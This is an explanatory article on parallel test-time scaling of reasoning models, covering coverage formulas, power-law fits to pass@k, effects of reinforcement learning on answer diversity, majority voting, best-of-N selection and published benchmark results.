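# Parallel test-time scaling: how the performance of reasoning models grows with the number of instances running at once

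## Running many instances of a reasoning model at once

Parallel test-time scaling means running many copies of one AI model on the same problem at the same time, without further training, to get a better or faster answer than one copy would give. In 2026, the number of copies ranges from a handful that vote on the answer to a maths question up to thousands that send one another messages. How much each additional copy helps depends on how the copies work together and on what is measured.

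### Tokens, reasoning models and test-time compute

A large language model produces text in tokens, which are usually short words or parts of longer ones. For scale, 80,000 tokens make roughly 60,000 English words, about the length of a short novel. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. A single run therefore cannot compute its 500th token before the 499th exists. Because the draw is random, two runs on the same question usually produce different text. Without that randomness, there would be little point in giving the same model the same question twice.

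An instance is a running copy of a model with its own context, the text it works from. Many instances can share the same weights, the numbers set during training, so going from one instance to a thousand takes more chips but not a new model.

Unlike an ordinary chat model, which starts on its answer at once, a reasoning model is trained to first write out a long chain of thought, in which it works through cases, rules some out and builds on what it has already found. Test-time compute, also called inference compute, is the computing power a model uses after training, including to produce this text. Developers use training compute in advance to make the model better in general, whereas test-time compute goes to the task at hand. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* reproduces two curves that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. They show its score on AIME,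 a hard American school mathematics exam, rising with each kind of compute. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor.

Extra compute at test time does not help with every task. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2025) expected it to help most when the model already has the knowledge it needs and the difficulty lies in drawing conclusions from it. In an interview for Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown gave the contrasting example of asking a model without web access for a person's date of birth. If the date is not in the weights, an hour of thinking yields at best an educated guess.

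### Thinking longer, or running more instances

Parallel scaling uses more compute by running more instances at the same time, whereas sequential scaling lets one instance think or act for longer. Some researchers treat the two as axes of one map. In the map described in The Decoder's *Researchers let Claude Code discover AI scaling algorithms*, width is the number of solution paths that run at once and depth is how far each one goes. A method that runs 64 full-length attempts has large width and depth, while one very long chain of thought has a width of one.

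Sequential scaling is the more natural of the two because each step can use everything that came before it, but it makes users wait. Brown, who worked on o1 and now works on systems of many agents, described the limit in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), published as *Noam Brown*: "as you push that further and further, you hit a latency bottleneck". He added that nobody wants to wait three years for a response. He compares using multiple agents to people forming a team when they are in a hurry.

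Two numbers measure the trade-off. Total tokens is the number of tokens that all instances generate together, and it is the main driver of cost. The critical path is the longest chain of tokens that the instances must generate one after another, and it sets the minimum waiting time. For example, one instance can write 80,000 tokens, or eight instances can write 10,000 each in parallel. The total is the same, but the critical path is eight times shorter with eight instances.

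According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14× faster with Ultrafast mode* (2026), OpenAI's fastest service for GPT-5.6 Sol generates up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the speed of the standard service. The standard service therefore generates around 54 tokens a second, the speed used to calculate the waiting times below.

| Arrangement | Total tokens | Critical path | Waiting time |
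|---|---|---|---|
| One instance writes 80,000 tokens | 80,000 | 80,000 | about 25 minutes |
| Eight instances write 10,000 each | 80,000 | 10,000 | about 3 minutes |
| Eight instances write 10,000 each, then one writes a combined answer of 2,000 | 82,000 | 12,000 | under 4 minutes |
| 100 instances write 10,000 each | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | about 3 minutes |

The last row shows most of the appeal of parallel scaling, because the bill is more than twelve times that of the first row and the user still waits three minutes. Faster chips shorten the wait in every row by the same factor. At 750 tokens a second, the single long chain takes under two minutes and the eight short ones take 13 seconds.

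Wall-clock time, or actual elapsed time, is usually longer than the critical path implies, because instances also wait for things other than tokens. In *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (2025), a multi-agent system took three minutes and six steps to answer a question about how many studio albums the singer Mercedes Sosa published between 2000 and 2009, and it spent part of that time waiting for websites to respond. Faster token generation would not shorten a 20-minute compilation or a day-long experiment either.

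Brown's Stanford lecture slides, *RL for LLMs*, list voting and similar parallel methods as lower in latency but less compute-efficient than a chain of thought. Eight instances that start from the same question will repeat much of each other's work, and none can build on another's findings unless something passes those findings between them. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, in his letter *Agents Running in Parallel Get There Faster*, thinks this waste is often worthwhile because token prices keep falling while users are no more willing to wait.

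### Three parallel arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, every instance works on the same problem independently, and a selection step then picks or builds one final answer. In majority voting, also called self-consistency, the system returns the most common final answer. In best-of-N, a verifier scores each of N attempts and the system keeps the one with the highest score. A verifier is anything that can check or score an attempt, such as a test suite for a program, a proof checker for a theorem, or a second model trained to grade answers. The critical path is the longest single attempt plus the selection step.

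In the second arrangement, the parallel work happens inside one answer. The model starts writing, splits its reasoning into several threads that run at the same time, then gathers the results and continues as one text. A fixed rule can decide where to split, or developers can train the model to decide. AIhub calls the trained version adaptive parallel reasoning, in which the model chooses when to split, how many threads to start and how to coordinate them. This works well for a long calculation with three separate cases, but not for a proof in which every line depends on the one before, because the critical path stays as long as the whole text.

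The third arrangement is the agent team, in which several agents work on one task and can read each other's messages or notes. An agent is an instance that acts through tools over many steps, for example by running code and reading the result. Some teams have a manager that hands out jobs. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies flat teams, where each agent has its own context and its own sandbox (a closed-off computer environment) and can read or post to a shared forum at any time. The critical path is harder to determine in agent teams, because an agent that needs another agent's result has to wait for it, and such waits can form chains across the team.

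The arrangements can also be combined. Wang and colleagues describe dividing a budget of B agents into B/k teams of k members each. With 100 agents, k = 1 gives 100 independent attempts, k = 100 gives one big team, and k = 10 gives ten separate teams of ten, from which a verifier keeps the best result.

### History

Before 2024, the usual way to get more out of a finished language model was to sample it repeatedly. In best-of-N, for which Snell and colleagues cite 2021 work by Cobbe and colleagues, a learned verifier picks the best sample. Another method was voting. According to Brown's slides, it raised the score of Minerva, a mathematics model, from 33.6% to 50.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, although the gains levelled off before 100 samples. In September 2024, OpenAI presented o1, which shifted the focus to the length of the chain of thought. According to OpenAI's *Learning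 to reason with LLMs*, the earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME exams, and o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each. Parallel sampling raised o1's score further, to 83% with a vote among 64 attempts and to 93% when a learned scoring function re-ranked 1,000 attempts. Over the next year, though, progress came mainly from longer sequential reasoning. In Brown's summary, o1 worked for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, and the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours.

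OpenAI began recruiting for work on multi-agent systems as soon as o1 was out. The Decoder's *What comes after o1* quotes Brown's announcement that his team saw such systems as "a path to even better AI reasoning". In June 2025 he told Latent Space that the team still had nothing to announce, and that he expected cost and wall-clock time to limit ever longer thinking. A year later, one product offered both kinds of scaling. GPT-5.6 Sol has a "max" mode for deeper reasoning and an "ultra" mode that hands parts of a task to sub-agents in parallel, as The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Claude Mythos rival GPT-5.6 Sol under government access* reports. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding benchmark, Sol scored 88.8% and Sol Ultra 91.9%. The number of instances then grew quickly. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems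 in mathematics. In October, thousands of agents in a biology project each studied one genetic change in mouse brain cells and finished in 32 minutes, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease*. On the largest workload, a single agent cited 11 scientific references and the distributed agents cited more than 700, which is better evidence of how much they read than of whether they were right.

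### What a curve against the number of instances plots

Published charts often plot something like "performance" against the number of instances. "Performance" can mean any of three quantities, which change differently as the number of instances grows.

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one of N attempts is correct. It never falls as N grows, because earlier correct attempts still count. Measuring it requires an answer key or a perfect checker, and a user without either cannot reliably pick out the correct attempt when there is one.

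Accuracy after selection is the share of problems for which the system's final answer is correct. Suppose ten instances each try 100 problems, and on 80 of those problems at least one instance gets the right answer. Coverage is then 80%. If the right answer is in the minority on 20 of those 80 problems, a majority vote returns it on only 60, so accuracy after voting is 60%. A proof checker that recognises every correct attempt would reach 80%. In the o1 results, both the number of attempts and the selection method changed between 83% and 93%, so their effects can't be separated. Coverage over those 1,000 attempts was at least 93%, however, because re-ranking can only return an answer that one of the attempts contains.

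Some tasks, such as making a program run as fast as possible, have better and worse scores but no right answer. For these, Wang and colleagues use the expected best score among N samples, which combines the two quantities when the verifier is reliable. In their example, five runs score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. One run picked at random scores 5.4 on average, the better of two runs scores 7.1 on average, and the best of all five scores 9. The second run adds 1.7 points, and the next three together add 1.9.

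Time to a given result is how long N instances take to reach a fixed target, such as a score or a finished proof. A large group can do very well on this measure without reaching anything that a small group could not. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports an example from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Opus 5.5. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but with more time the groups of 10 and 30 caught up. The two-hour results alone would suggest that 100 agents are much more capable, but the later results suggest that they are mostly faster.

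Many disagreements about parallel scaling come from confusing these quantities. For the same model and problems, coverage can still be rising at 100 attempts even though voting accuracy stopped improving at 20. Ramez Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* argues that more agents are useful for speed and much less useful for solving harder problems. Time savings are consistent with this claim. Evidence against it would be a problem that a large group solves and a small group does not, however long the small group runs.

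The choice of horizontal axis also affects the comparison. Eight instances of 10,000 tokens each will nearly always look better than one instance of 10,000 tokens, because they use eight times the compute. Compared with one instance of 80,000 tokens, they use the same number of tokens and finish much sooner, but may perform better or worse. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, Brown proposes that evaluators report performance as a curve against compute instead of a single number.

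## Independent attempts and the chance that one succeeds

When N instances attempt the same problem without any contact, a short formula gives their coverage. Let p be the chance that one attempt at the problem is correct. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Since no attempt influences another, all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

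If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% with 10 attempts, 63% with 100, and 95% with 299. For any small p, 1/p attempts give a chance of about 63%, and 3/p attempts give about 95%. A problem that a model solves once in 10,000 tries therefore needs around 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of success.

Attempts by copies of one model are independent almost by construction, because the software draws each one separately from the same probabilities. The copies share the same p, which depends on the model, the problem, the prompt, the sampling settings and the maximum length of an attempt. Running more copies changes none of these.

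### From one problem to a whole benchmark

A benchmark contains problems with very different values of p, so its average curve has a different shape from the curve for any one problem. The table applies the formula to an invented benchmark of four problems.

| Attempts per problem | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 2.8% |
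| 10 | 65% | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% | 43% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% | 68% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% | 91% |

Each problem goes from unlikely to almost certain to be solved within about two rows of the table. The average rises across the whole table because the chance of success rises for different problems at different rows. From ten attempts on, each tenfold increase adds 22 to 25 points to the average, which would be nearly a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis.

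In *Large Language Monkeys*, Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured such curves at a scale nobody had systematically covered before. They used five tasks: school-level math word problems from GSM8K, harder competition problems from MATH, formal proofs in Lean from MiniF2F, programming contest problems from CodeContests, and real software bugs from SWE-bench Lite. On the first four tasks, Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters each made 10,000 attempts per problem. On the software bugs, where one attempt is a long exchange with code-editing tools, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made 250 attempts per bug.

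Coverage rose on all five tasks. DeepSeek's model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama reached 82.9% coverage on MATH after 100 attempts and 98.4% after 10,000. Some of the steepest gains came from very weak models. Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, and Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. All these models date from 2024 or earlier and answer without the long chain of thought of a reasoning model, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, though the shape of the curves has held up better.

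Brown and colleagues modeled the logarithm of coverage as a power law in the number of attempts, c ≈ exp(a·k^b), where c is coverage after k attempts and a and b are constants for each model and task. The fit was good for most model-task pairs but poor for some, most obviously Llama on the Lean proofs. They also noticed that when the number of attempts is plotted on a logarithmic axis, the curves of models from one family have nearly the same shape and differ mainly by a sideways shift. Within a family, switching to a stronger model therefore raises coverage roughly as much as multiplying the number of attempts by a constant.

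### Where the power law comes from

This power law is puzzling at first because the formula for a single problem implies exponential decay, in which each additional batch of attempts cuts the remaining chance of failure by the same factor. In a power law, it takes a tenfold increase in attempts to cut the remaining failures by a constant factor. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) plotted the Pythia results separately for each of 128 MATH problems and found that every problem followed the exponential, while the average across problems followed a power law.

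Their explanation depends on how many problems have a very small p. If f(p) is the density of success chances across the benchmark, the share of problems still unsolved after N attempts is the integral of (1 − p)^N · f(p) over p from 0 to 1. For large N, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np), which is nearly 1 when p is far below 1/N and nearly 0 when p is far above it. So the problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts are roughly those the model solves less than once in 1,000 tries.

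Now suppose that close to zero the density behaves like C·p^(b−1), for some positive constants C and b. Substituting x = Np takes N out of the integral:

unsolved share ≈ ∫ C·p^(b−1)·e^(−Np) dp = C·Γ(b)·N^(−b)

Γ is the gamma function, and its value here depends only on b, so the unsolved share falls as N^(−b). When that share is small, it nearly equals the negative logarithm of coverage, the quantity in the published fits, so both follow the same power law. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse. Under mild conditions, if the average follows a power law with exponent b, the density near zero must have the form p^(b−1).

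The exponent b is smaller, and the unsolved share falls more slowly, when more problems have a success chance p near zero. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then b = 1 and the unsolved share is exactly 1/(N + 1), so ten times the attempts leave about a tenth of the failures. If p follows a Beta(α, β) distribution, a flexible family of curves on [0, 1], then b = α. With b = 0.3, ten times the attempts only halve the unsolved share.

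The value of b therefore depends on both the model and the set of problems. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common partly because benchmark designers deliberately spread the difficulty of their problems, and partly because researchers find tidy curves more worth publishing. A set with no very hard problems does not produce a power law. In an earlier experiment on harmful prompts, one Llama 3 model complied with every prompt within the sampling budget, and its curve rose faster than any power law.

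The benchmark curve is also a poor guide for a single open problem. The chance that at least one of N independent attempts solves it is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the unknown chance that any one attempt succeeds. Each failure is evidence that p is low. After 1,000 failures in a row, the 95% upper limit on p is about 0.3%, so p could still be anywhere from zero to 1 in 400.

### Predicting the curve from a few attempts

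Running ten thousand attempts at every problem is expensive, so researchers would like to run a few dozen and extrapolate. They can estimate coverage without extrapolating for any N up to the number of attempts they made. If 2 of 100 attempts at a problem succeeded, the chance that a random ten of those 100 include a success is 19%, and averaging this chance over all problems gives an unbiased estimate of coverage at N = 10. This method can't estimate coverage for N above 100.

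The usual next step has been to fit a straight line through the measured points on logarithmic axes. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why this goes wrong. (Pass@k is another name for coverage after k attempts.) The points all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are noisier than others. More seriously, the slope at small N may be a poor guide to the slope at large N. For an invented benchmark whose unsolved share after N attempts is 0.9/N + 0.1/N^0.2, a line through the values at 1 and 10 attempts predicts that 0.4% of the problems remain unsolved at 1,000 attempts. The true figure is 2.6%, because the second term shrinks more slowly and makes up most of the total by then. In the paper's tests on real data, the line sometimes predicted more than 100% coverage.

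Estimating the distribution of p and computing the curve from it works better than fitting a straight line. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the distribution by sorting problems into bins by measured success rate. On synthetic data with a known exponent, their relative error was about ten times smaller than the straight line's. Kazdan and colleagues, a partly overlapping team, found that binning still distorts the result and consistently underestimates coverage at large N. They instead fit a Beta distribution directly to the raw counts of successes and attempts. They also always make the next attempt at the problem with the fewest successes so far because, as derived above, whether p is 25% or 75% makes no difference at N = 1,000, while whether it is 0.05% or 0.5% makes a large one.

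They checked the predictions against existing collections of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems, from CodeContests, MATH and a set of harmful requests. For N up to 1,000, the new method came closest to the true curve across models and datasets. The uneven budget clearly helped on synthetic data, but on the real data they could not separate its benefit from that of the better fit.

The prediction has three limits. The 10,000 attempts per problem used as ground truth are too few to test it for success chances below about 0.01%, and a developer with hundreds of millions of users cares about much rarer events, including dangerous ones. It also assumes fresh attempts with a fixed p, so it doesn't apply to systems in which an instance reads test results or earlier attempts and tries again. Finally, a Beta distribution gives no weight to p = 0 exactly, so the fitted curve always approaches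 100% as attempts increase, though the success rate on a real benchmark may level off below that.

### Problems that more attempts do not solve

In practice, p is zero or effectively zero on some problems, even though a model that gives every possible text some tiny probability would, in theory, eventually write the right answer to anything.

Some of these zeros come from errors in the test. Llama 3 70B solved every GSM8K problem in Brown and colleagues' sample except one, and the answer key for that problem was wrong. It lists an average loss of $3 at the races, but the correct figure is $3.50. Other zeros come from the set-up. The Lean experiments cut every proof off at 200 tokens, so a theorem whose shortest proof is longer than that could not be proved in any number of attempts. On CodeContests, the software discarded the least likely tokens at each step, which gives some correct programs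 a probability of zero. Some zeros reflect the model. All eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, failed every CodeContests problem in all 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues guess that Pythia saw too little code in training.

If a share z of a benchmark is out of reach in this way, coverage levels off at 1 − z. A curve that flattens at 90% could mean that a tenth of the problems are impossible for the model, or that a tenth have p around one in a million. Running enough attempts to distinguish the two cases is impractical, and for most purposes they are equally bad.

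If a model consistently misreads a question, every instance tends to misread it, so p is low for all of them. The coverage formula still holds, but these shared errors hurt voting more. Suppose 30% of attempts give the right answer and 40% give the same wrong one. Ten attempts contain at least one right answer 97% of the time, but the wrong answer becomes more likely to win the vote as more instances take part.

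Copies of one model share weak points, so a different model might solve problems they miss. In *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026) had a system revise its own answers repeatedly and found that it often got stuck on one group of answers, which ended its search. When they switched between two models during the revisions, the system's accuracy was 3.3 percentage points higher than that of independent attempts with a matched amount of compute. The gain is modest and may not come from mixing models alone, because each attempt also built on earlier ones, but it fits the idea that the remaining failures are partly specific to one model.

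### Reinforcement learning and the loss of variety

Reasoning models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the text of correct attempts more likely and that of wrong ones less likely. This raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds, but its effect on the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds is less favourable.

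Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models were ahead at one attempt, in one case by nearly 30 points, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva question set, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, a model's single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while its coverage at 256 attempts declined.

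Two invented problems show how both can happen. The base model solves one 10% of the time and the other 2%, and training changes these rates to 70% and 0.1%. Average single-attempt accuracy rises from 6% to 35%. At 128 attempts, however, the base model has 96% coverage and the trained model 56%, because the trained model rarely solves the second problem. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in the success rates of a 7-billion-parameter model. After training, more problems had a success rate near 100%, fewer had rates of 10% or 20%, and more had a rate of zero.

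Lucky guesses could produce a similar result. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,000 blind guesses per problem would include the correct answer for about 63% of problems, and a base model with more scattered answers would benefit more. To check for this, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of the 25 hard problems it solved, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained model. These counts are small but give no sign that guessing explains the gap. The programming results also suggest that it doesn't, since passing a full set of tests by luck is close to impossible.

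Researchers disagree about the cause. One idea is that a trained model's output is less random. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's randomness to match the base model's, its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so reduced randomness explains only part of the loss. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) attributes the loss to chance. The training objective rewards two correct ways to solve a problem equally, but each update uses only a few attempts. One approach will happen to appear more often, training reinforces it, and over many updates the others fade away. If so, more attempts per update should help. Yue and colleagues had already increased the number from 8 to 32 per problem, and saw a slight improvement that did not close the gap.

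*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning of this kind mostly reweights what the base model could already produce. If so, it can make a rare correct approach more likely or eliminate it, but can't add a new one. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) disputes that the decline proves the training teaches nothing new. A problem with p = 5% already has coverage above 99.99% at 256 attempts, so raising p to 50% barely changes coverage, while a loss of variety can still lower it. Average coverage at large N can therefore fall even when the model improves on some problems.

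By contrast, in *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), three of four trained models kept a clear lead over their base versions up to 16 attempts. The lead shrank only for the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. But Yue and colleagues' curves crossed at more than 16 attempts, so the two findings hardly conflict.

Recent work suggests that the trade-off is avoidable. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes a hybrid in which the base model, Qwen3-4B, writes most of the text and adopts the trained model's choices only at a few points. The hybrid solved 18.98% of problems in one attempt, against 19.77% for the fully trained model, and had higher coverage than that model at 256 attempts. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports broader coverage from evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights, than from GRPO, a standard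 reinforcement learning method. Qwen3-4B is much smaller than frontier models, and the largest model in Yue and colleagues' mathematics tests had 32 billion parameters. It remains open whether much more training would eventually give a model higher coverage than its base version at large N.

A trained model gets most of its coverage from the first few attempts because training has moved problems away from the middle of the difficulty range, where additional attempts help most.

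### The best of N scores

On tasks graded by score rather than as right or wrong, the equivalent of coverage is the expected best score among N attempts. If F(s) is the probability that one attempt scores s or less, then the best of N independent attempts scores s or less with probability F(s)^N, because every attempt must score s or less.

*OptScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to work out how many attempts are enough. The chance that the best of N attempts beats a threshold s is 1 − F(s)^N, which is the coverage formula with "scores above s" in place of "is correct". Beating the threshold with confidence α takes log(1 − α) / log F(s) attempts, rounded up. For a threshold that one attempt in 100 beats and a confidence of 95%, this gives 299 attempts, as before.

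The expected best score itself is simple if scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Every score is then μ plus σ times a standard normal number, and the expected best of N is

μ + σ·a_N

where a_N is the expected largest of N standard normal numbers. It is 1.54 for N = 10, 2.51 for N = 100 and 3.24 for N = 1,000. On a task with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, one attempt averages 50, the best of ten averages 65, the best of 100 averages 75 and the best of 1,000 averages 82. The first nine additional instances add 15 points, the next 90 add 10, and the next 900 add 7.

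A rough argument explains the slowdown. The share of attempts more than t standard deviations above the mean falls about as fast as e^(−t²/2), so among N attempts the expected number above t is around N·e^(−t²/2). The best attempt should lie near the point where this number drops to one, which is t = √(2 ln N). This estimate is too high for practical values of N (it gives 2.15, 3.03 and 3.72 for the three cases above), but the best attempt does improve roughly in proportion to √(ln N), which grows very slowly.

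Because σ multiplies a_N, making attempts more varied can help more than running more of them. If a change of prompts doubled the standard deviation of scores without lowering the mean, the best of ten attempts would be expected to beat the mean by 3.08 of the old standard deviations, nearly as much as the best of 1,000 attempts did before. Usually such a change also lowers the mean somewhat. The same formula applies to the best of several agent teams, using the mean and standard deviation of team scores.

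The analysis above assumes that scores follow a bell curve, but the expected best score depends most on the distribution's upper tail. The table gives this score, in standard deviations above the mean, for three distribution shapes.

| Attempts | Normal scores | Uniform scores (hard upper limit) | Exponential scores (longer upper tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.42 | 1.93 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.70 | 4.19 |
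| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.73 | 6.49 |

If scores have a hard upper limit, the best score barely improves after 100 attempts. If the tail is exponential, every tenfold increase in attempts adds 2.3 standard deviations to the best score. If the tail follows a power law, every tenfold increase multiplies the best score by a constant. Scores between 0 and 1 from a trained verifier have hard limits, and OptScale models them with a normal distribution cut off at both ends. A research task where most attempts do the obvious thing and one in a thousand finds a new idea may be closer to a power law. Ten or twenty trial runs will seldom include an example from the part of the tail that determines how much additional attempts help.

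### Measurements on reasoning models

Most published curves for recent models plot accuracy after selection, since that is what a user gets. Chen, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *OMIBench*, tested models that read both images and text on more than 1,000 olympiad problems in biology, chemistry, mathematics and physics, each of which requires information from several images. The best single-model score was 50.53%, from Gemini 3 Pro. With majority voting, each doubling of the number of attempts added about the same number of points. A vote needs few attempts to find the right answer when the model gives that answer much more often than any other, and many when it gives it only slightly more often. A test whose problems vary widely in this margin should therefore show this kind of gradual gain. The gain has to end once the vote finds the right answer on every problem where it is the model's most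 likely answer.

The OptScale experiments showed less room for improvement. Wang and colleagues ran two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and the larger QwQ-32B, with 8 attempts per problem and again with 64 (60 for QwQ). They compared majority voting with best-of-N, in which a trained verifier scores the attempts. The figures are percentages of problems answered correctly.

| Model and test | Best of 8 | Best of 64 or 60 | Vote of 8 | Vote of 64 or 60 |
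|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-7B, MATH-500 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 93.4 | 93.4 |
| R1-Distill-7B, AIME 2024 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| R1-Distill-7B, AIME 2025 | 43.3 | 53.3 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| QwQ-32B, MATH-500 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 95.2 | 95.4 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2024 | 73.3 | 76.7 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 63.3 |

Each AIME test has 30 problems, so a difference of 3.3 points is one problem, and the largest gain in the table is three problems. The models wrote about eight times as many tokens to achieve these gains. MATH-500 left little room for improvement even before the extra attempts. AIME 2025 left more, but QwQ-32B missed ten of the 30 problems with both 8 and 60 attempts. Either the right answers did not appear among the 60 attempts, or they did and the verifier failed to select them. Accuracy after selection does not show which happened.

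## Choosing one answer from many attempts

A system that returns one of its own attempts is right only if at least one attempt is correct and the system picks a correct one. Accuracy after selection is therefore a product:

accuracy = coverage × chance of picking a correct attempt when there is one

In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) call the second factor conversion and measure it separately from coverage. In one test, the low-cost model GLM-5 wrote three programs for each of 100 tasks. At least one of the three was correct on 88 tasks, but the system submitted a correct program on only 55, so conversion was 62.5%. Perfect selection from the same programs would have raised the score to 88 tasks, while perfect coverage at the same conversion would have raised it only to 62 or 63.

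Conversion also tends to fall as N grows, because correct attempts are rare on the problems that a system covers only at large N. If ten attempts cover 80% of problems and conversion is 75%, accuracy is 60%. If 100 attempts cover 96% and conversion is 62.5%, accuracy is still 60%, with ten times the compute. Selection also matters for the strongest models. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of command-line tasks, the coverage of five attempts exceeds single-attempt accuracy by 13.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 points for Fable 5.1. A system gains those points only if it can tell which of the five attempts succeeded.

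### Majority voting

Voting uses no tokens beyond the attempts themselves, but it needs final answers that software can compare, such as numbers. It is little use for essays or programs, since two good essays or two correct programs are rarely identical.

A vote returns the model's most common answer, so the result depends on how the wrong attempts are distributed. Suppose each attempt is right 30% of the time. With scattered errors, the other 70% is split evenly among 14 wrong answers, at 5% each. With one common error, a single wrong answer comes up 35% of the time and seven others come up 5% of the time each. The table shows the chance that the vote is right, with ties broken at random.

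| Attempts | Coverage | Vote, scattered errors | Vote, one common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 68% | 40% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 27% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 2% |

With one common wrong answer, a vote among ten attempts is correct more often than a single attempt, a vote among 100 is correct slightly less often than a single attempt, and a vote among 1,000 is almost always wrong, even though about 300 of the 1,000 attempts are correct.

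Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that voting accuracy on a benchmark levels off at the share of problems whose most probable answer is right, because each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability as N grows. They checked this with Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model from 2024, which made 256 attempts at each of 500 competition problems. Coverage reached 88%, while voting accuracy stopped rising at about 45% after about 64 attempts. The right answer had an outright majority on only 20% of the problems, so in more than half of the vote's successes it won with a minority of the votes because the errors were scattered among different answers.

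Newer reasoning models lose less at this step. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) had three open reasoning models each answer 150 competition questions 16 times. The majority vote was right in 78.4% of cases and the right answer was among the 16 in 87.7%, so conversion was 89%. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 only 43% of the time, so no selection method could have corrected most of these errors.

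They then gathered eight more responses per question and replaced the voted answer when enough of the eight agreed on a different one. More reasoning by the same model changed almost nothing, because it usually confirmed the vote or reached no agreement. Having the model write programs, then running them, worked better. When six of the eight had to agree, the programs corrected 2.59 answers per 100 and made no correct answers wrong. Responses from a more accurate model corrected more answers, but combining the two models was never clearly better than using the more accurate one alone.

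Voting can also raise average accuracy slightly while lowering accuracy on many problems. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), voting raised the average accuracy of two small models on 198 hard science problems from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3%, but lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the problems for one model and 65.7% for the other. This is expected from the table, since voting pushes each problem towards always right or always wrong.

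### Running tests

A test suite can identify a correct program that only one attempt in a hundred produces, which a vote cannot do. Testing only works if a computer can run the attempts and the tests already exist. Its main weakness is that wrong programs sometimes pass.

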